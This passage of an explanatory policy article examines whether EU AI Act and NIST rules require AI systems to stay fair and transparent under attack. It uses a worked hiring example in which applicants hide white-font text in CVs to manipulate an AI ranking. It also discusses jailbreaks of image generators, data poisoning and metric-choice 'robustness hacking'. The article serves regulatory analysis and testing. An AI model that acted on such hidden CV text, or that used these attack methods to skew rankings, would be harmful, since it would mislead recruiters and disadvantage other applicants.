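These duties don't apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them. The National Law Review reports that the duties now take effect on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026 for systems used in areas such as employment, education and credit. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a guide from Slovenia's communications regulator AKOS, gives 2 August 2028 as the date for AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices. The amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, cites delays in technical standards as one reason for easing the burden on companies.

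### Do bias, transparency and oversight have to hold under attack?

Article 10 requires providers to examine their data for biases that could lead to discrimination, and to take measures against any they find. The article covers the data used to build and test the system and doesn't mention attacks.

*On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) turns Articles 9 to 15 of the EU AI Act into a checklist for hiring systems. Under Article 13, the instructions must state the levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity that the provider has tested and, "when appropriate", how well the system performs for particular groups of people. A provider could meet both requirements without measuring how well the system performs for each group when the system is under attack.

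Article 14 requires that the people overseeing a system can interpret its output, notice anomalies and override it. Oversight must also reduce risks from "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which could include some attacks. But the article doesn't expressly require a provider to test whether an attacker could change the explanation an overseer relies on.

*From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (2026) sorted the Act's requirements by the risks they address. It classified 8 of the 12 requirements in Article 14 as specific to AI, including those on over-reliance and insufficient human intervention. Data poisoning and lack of robustness came under Article 15, where 6 of the 8 requirements were specific to AI.

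Read more broadly, Article 15 might require providers to prevent attacks that make their systems unfair. It requires systems to resist attacks that alter their outputs, and a hiring system's shortlist is an output, so an attack that reduces the number of women on it would count. Recital 77, one of the Act's explanatory passages, also mentions risks to fundamental rights when it discusses cybersecurity assessments for some high-risk systems. It is less clear that providers would have to measure fairness under attack to prove they had prevented such attacks.

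### Testing the most capable general-purpose models

Article 55 of the EU AI Act covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which by default include any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. Developers of these models must carry out and document adversarial testing and provide an "adequate" level of cybersecurity. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) points out that the Act does not also require these models to withstand accidental problems, such as noisy data.

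The testing is meant to find systemic risks, meaning significant effects such as those on public health, security or society as a whole. A model could do well in these tests and still rank one employer's applicants unfairly when somebody manipulates the CVs.

The company that builds a hiring system on the model may not see the test results either. Punzi and colleagues explain that the model's developer gives its full technical documentation only to the authorities and gives companies that build on the model a shorter version. The Act puts the description of adversarial testing in the full version.

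### A ban that depends on robustness

The Digital Omnibus also banned AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026. It can apply even to a system designed for something else, if such material is a foreseeable and reproducible result and the system lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards.

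To be adequate under the amendment's explanatory text, those safeguards must match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the images or make them sufficiently unlikely, even when people try to get round the safeguards in foreseeable ways that don't require significant technical modification. If someone reports that users have got round the safeguards, the provider must take reasonable corrective measures.

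A provider therefore can't rely only on evidence that its image generator refuses plain requests, because the system's legality also depends on its resistance to jailbreaks. The rule covers only these harms, though, and doesn't set how many attempts a safeguard must withstand.

### What the Act means by "robustness"

In machine learning, "robustness" often includes resistance to attack. Nolte and colleagues argue that in Article 15 it covers accidental errors and faults, while deliberate attacks come under "cybersecurity". By contrast, *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) uses "robustness" for a system's ability to work as intended when people deliberately try to subvert its safeguards. A provider that followed Nolte and colleagues' reading could test robustness with blurred scans and typing errors, but would have to address attacks under cybersecurity.

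The required level of robustness is also unclear. High-risk systems must be "as resilient as possible" to errors but only "resilient" to attacks. Nolte and colleagues think the standard for attacks may be slightly lower because providers have less control over attackers. The Act also allows some risk to remain, and Article 15 sets no numerical thresholds.

A provider can influence how robust a system appears by choosing the measure, which Nolte and colleagues call "robustness hacking". Suppose 50 of 1,000 applicants are suitable for a job. A system normally finds 40 of them and wrongly selects 40 others, so it is right about 95% of applicants. Under an attack, it finds only 20 of the suitable applicants and still wrongly selects 40 others. Its accuracy falls only to 93%, but the share of suitable applicants it finds falls from 80% to 40%.

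Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Vagueness*, argue that a robustness requirement means little until someone specifies "robustness of what" and "robustness to what". They compare two systems that detect disease in medical images. Researchers tested the kidney cancer system against six adversarial attacks, and the tuberculosis system by training it on Chinese patients' X-rays and testing it on American ones. Both were robustness tests, but a good result on one wouldn't predict a good result on the other.

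For fairness, the most important part of a robustness requirement is which property must be robust. Tamponi and colleagues describe a technical report on neural networks that the European standards bodies have adopted. The performance measures they list from it, such as accuracy, precision and recall, don't compare groups of people.

### Most of the technical standards are unfinished

Harmonised standards are supposed to supply the missing detail. They are voluntary, but authorities presume that a provider who follows one meets the legal requirements it covers. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the Commission checks each standard against the Act before listing it in the EU's Official Journal.

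The Commission originally asked for the standards by April 2025. To speed things up, the European standards bodies decided to skip the final vote on a draft if its public enquiry goes well. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), comments from the enquiry would then have to wait for the next version.

Digital Policy Alert reports that EN 18286, a standard on quality management, became applicable as a harmonised standard on 14 October 2026. It covers how a provider organises its work, so compliance doesn't show that a particular system resists attack. The draft on cybersecurity went to public enquiry in May 2026, according to iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282*. Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site, lists that draft as still in development, along with separate drafts on risk management, transparency and human oversight.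 Unless these documents refer to each other, a provider could follow all of them without ever testing one property while attacking another.

Tamponi and colleagues recommend adding standards for particular domains, each listing the disturbances that systems should withstand. A standard for hiring could name specific tricks that applicants use, which a standard for all AI systems is unlikely to do. They also propose a shared collection of tests that providers could add to as technology changes.

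### The NIST framework

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework (2023) is voluntary. Its diagram of trustworthy AI shows "valid and reliable" as the base for the other characteristics. The framework includes robustness in that base, but defines it as maintaining performance in a variety of circumstances.

The framework puts adversarial examples and data poisoning under a different heading, "secure and resilient", alongside safety, fairness, privacy and explainability. It therefore makes general reliability a condition for the other characteristics, but treats resistance to attack as one of them. Its recommended measurements likewise evaluate security and resilience separately from fairness and bias. However, it warns that addressing the characteristics one at a time won't make a system trustworthy.

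NIST's 2025 taxonomy of attacks, by Vassilev and colleagues, covers in more detail how the characteristics conflict. It notes that systems built only for accuracy tend to do worse on robustness and fairness, and that systems built for robustness may be less accurate and less fair. It leaves each organisation to decide its priorities for each use. In July 2025, the US government's AI Action Plan recommended removing references to diversity, equity and inclusion from the 2023 framework, which could weaken its guidance on fairness.

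### What providers offer as evidence

Providers usually show compliance with documents and test reports. The *Article 15* checklist from Fraunhofer FOKUS, a German research institute, includes yes-or-no items such as whether the provider has documented the system's error rates and completed robustness tests under difficult conditions. A "yes" shows that a report exists, but not whether the tests included a strong attack.

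Punzi and colleagues' checklist, developed with a bank, is much more detailed, with 94 items and 488 questions. Its suggested evidence about bias includes comparisons of outputs across demographic or language groups and tests with simulated applicants. Its questions under Article 15 cover adversarial examples and "white-fonting", in which applicants hide text in a CV, typically by making it the same colour as the page. They also cover whether security measures affect the Act's other requirements, so a provider that used adversarial training would have to document any effect on fairness.

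Smaller companies may start with an online compliance checker to find out which duties apply to them. *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (2026) warns that checkers that omit robustness or cybersecurity may steer users away from those safeguards.

If a provider collects evidence separately for each property, even thorough evidence can leave a gap. A bias audit on ordinary CVs and a security test that counts errors across all applicants can both produce good results even if an attack mainly harms one group. Checking explanations only on ordinary CVs can also miss attacks, since an attacker can sometimes change an explanation without changing the decision.

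### How much access do testers need?

Testing a model's properties under attack requires more access than an ordinary audit does. Casper, Ezell and colleagues argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that auditors who can only submit inputs and read outputs will miss problems. With access to the model's internal workings, auditors can run stronger attacks and examine how it reaches its answers. They also need information about how the developer trained and tested the model.

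Providers that build on another company's closed model have a similar problem. Punzi and colleagues mark some evidence, such as certain feature attributions, as available only for open models. The provider remains legally responsible for the whole system even if it can't inspect the model, which is the most important part.

The Digital Omnibus has two rules that may help. A company that supplies a model for a high-risk system must agree in writing with the system's provider on the information and technical access needed for compliance. If a company turns someone else's AI system into a high-risk one, the original provider must disclose known failure modes and give "targeted technical access, including for testing and validation". The original provider can avoid this duty by clearly stating that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. Both rules help companies that build AI systems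 but don't give independent auditors a right of access.

### A hiring system that passes its bias audit

Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply for jobs, and an AI system shortlists 200 of the men (20%) and 180 of the women (18%). US employment guidelines generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's as evidence of discrimination. The women's rate is 90% of the men's, so the system passes.

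Now suppose 100 of the men and 20 of the women hide text in their CVs that moves them to the top of the ranking. They take 120 of the 380 places. If the other men and women lose places in proportion, the remaining 260 go to about 131 men and 129 women. The system now shortlists 231 men and 149 women, so the women's rate is 64% of the men's and the system fails.

None of the applicants was trying to harm women. The result depends on who used the trick. If 60 men and 60 women had used it, the women's rate would have been about 93% of the men's. The table shows what each law or guideline would add to the original audit.

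| Law or guideline | Further checks | Repeat the bias audit under attack? |
|---|---|---|
| New York City's Local Law 144 | A new bias audit every year | Not required, but data from real use may include past attacks |
| AI Act, Article 10 | Examine the data for bias | Not mentioned |
| AI Act, Articles 13 and 14 | State the tested levels of robustness and cybersecurity; let recruiters interpret and override results | Not mentioned |
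| AI Act, Article 15 | Take measures against hidden text and poisoned data, where appropriate | Arguable |
| AI Act, Article 55 | The model's developer tests it against attacks, if it poses systemic risk | No |
| NIST framework (voluntary) | Evaluate security and fairness | Not specified |
| NIST taxonomy (voluntary) | None, but it describes attacks to consider | No |

Article 15 is the best basis for demanding the missing test, but a provider could argue that it doesn't apply, because it protects against "unauthorised third parties" and applicants are allowed to submit CVs. The likely reply is that applicants aren't authorised to manipulate the ranking. Nolte and colleagues' view that jailbreaks belong under cybersecurity supports this reply, since the people who write jailbreaks are often allowed to use the model too.

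### Should every property be retested under attack?

The hiring example supports a rule that providers should retest every trust property under attack. Separate tests of fairness and security would miss the problem, and the people it harms cannot find out about it. Cresswell's advice to measure every relevant property after any change also supports this rule, because a defence against hidden text might itself treat groups differently.

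Such a rule could be expensive. With five properties and four kinds of attack, a provider would need 20 tests for each version of its system, or 240 a year if it released a new version every month. Some tests would add little cost, because a provider that has already made manipulated CVs to test accuracy can calculate selection rates by group from the same results. Attacks designed to change those rates or the explanations would take more work.

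Measuring fairness also puts privacy at risk, because Cresswell notes that it usually means collecting sensitive information about people, which could leak. The Digital Omnibus lets providers use data such as ethnicity to detect bias only when strictly necessary and when other data, including synthetic data, would not be enough. Providers must delete the data once they have corrected the bias, if not earlier. A provider that learns of a new attack a year later may no longer have the data it needs to repeat the audit.

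The rule would also achieve little without a threat model. A provider could choose a weak attack, pass the test and advertise the result. In the hiring example, it could assume that equal numbers of men and women hide text, and the problem would no longer appear in the test results. Standards for particular domains could prevent this by specifying which attacks to test and who is assumed to use them, although they couldn't list every future attack.

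The best reason not to apply the rule to every system is that requirements should be proportionate to risk. Tamponi and colleagues point out that protection against attack is crucial for self-driving cars but may not matter to an epidemiologist who uses a model to forecast the spread of a virus. The AI Act already allows for such differences because it requires security measures "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks".

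A narrower rule would require retesting a property only where people have a motive and an opportunity to attack the system, and where the attack could affect that property. Job applicants have a motive to manipulate a hiring system, and they can easily hide text in a CV. The provider would therefore have to repeat its bias audit with manipulated CVs, under several assumptions about which applicants hide text, and check that the explanations shown to recruiters still reveal why those applicants ranked so highly.
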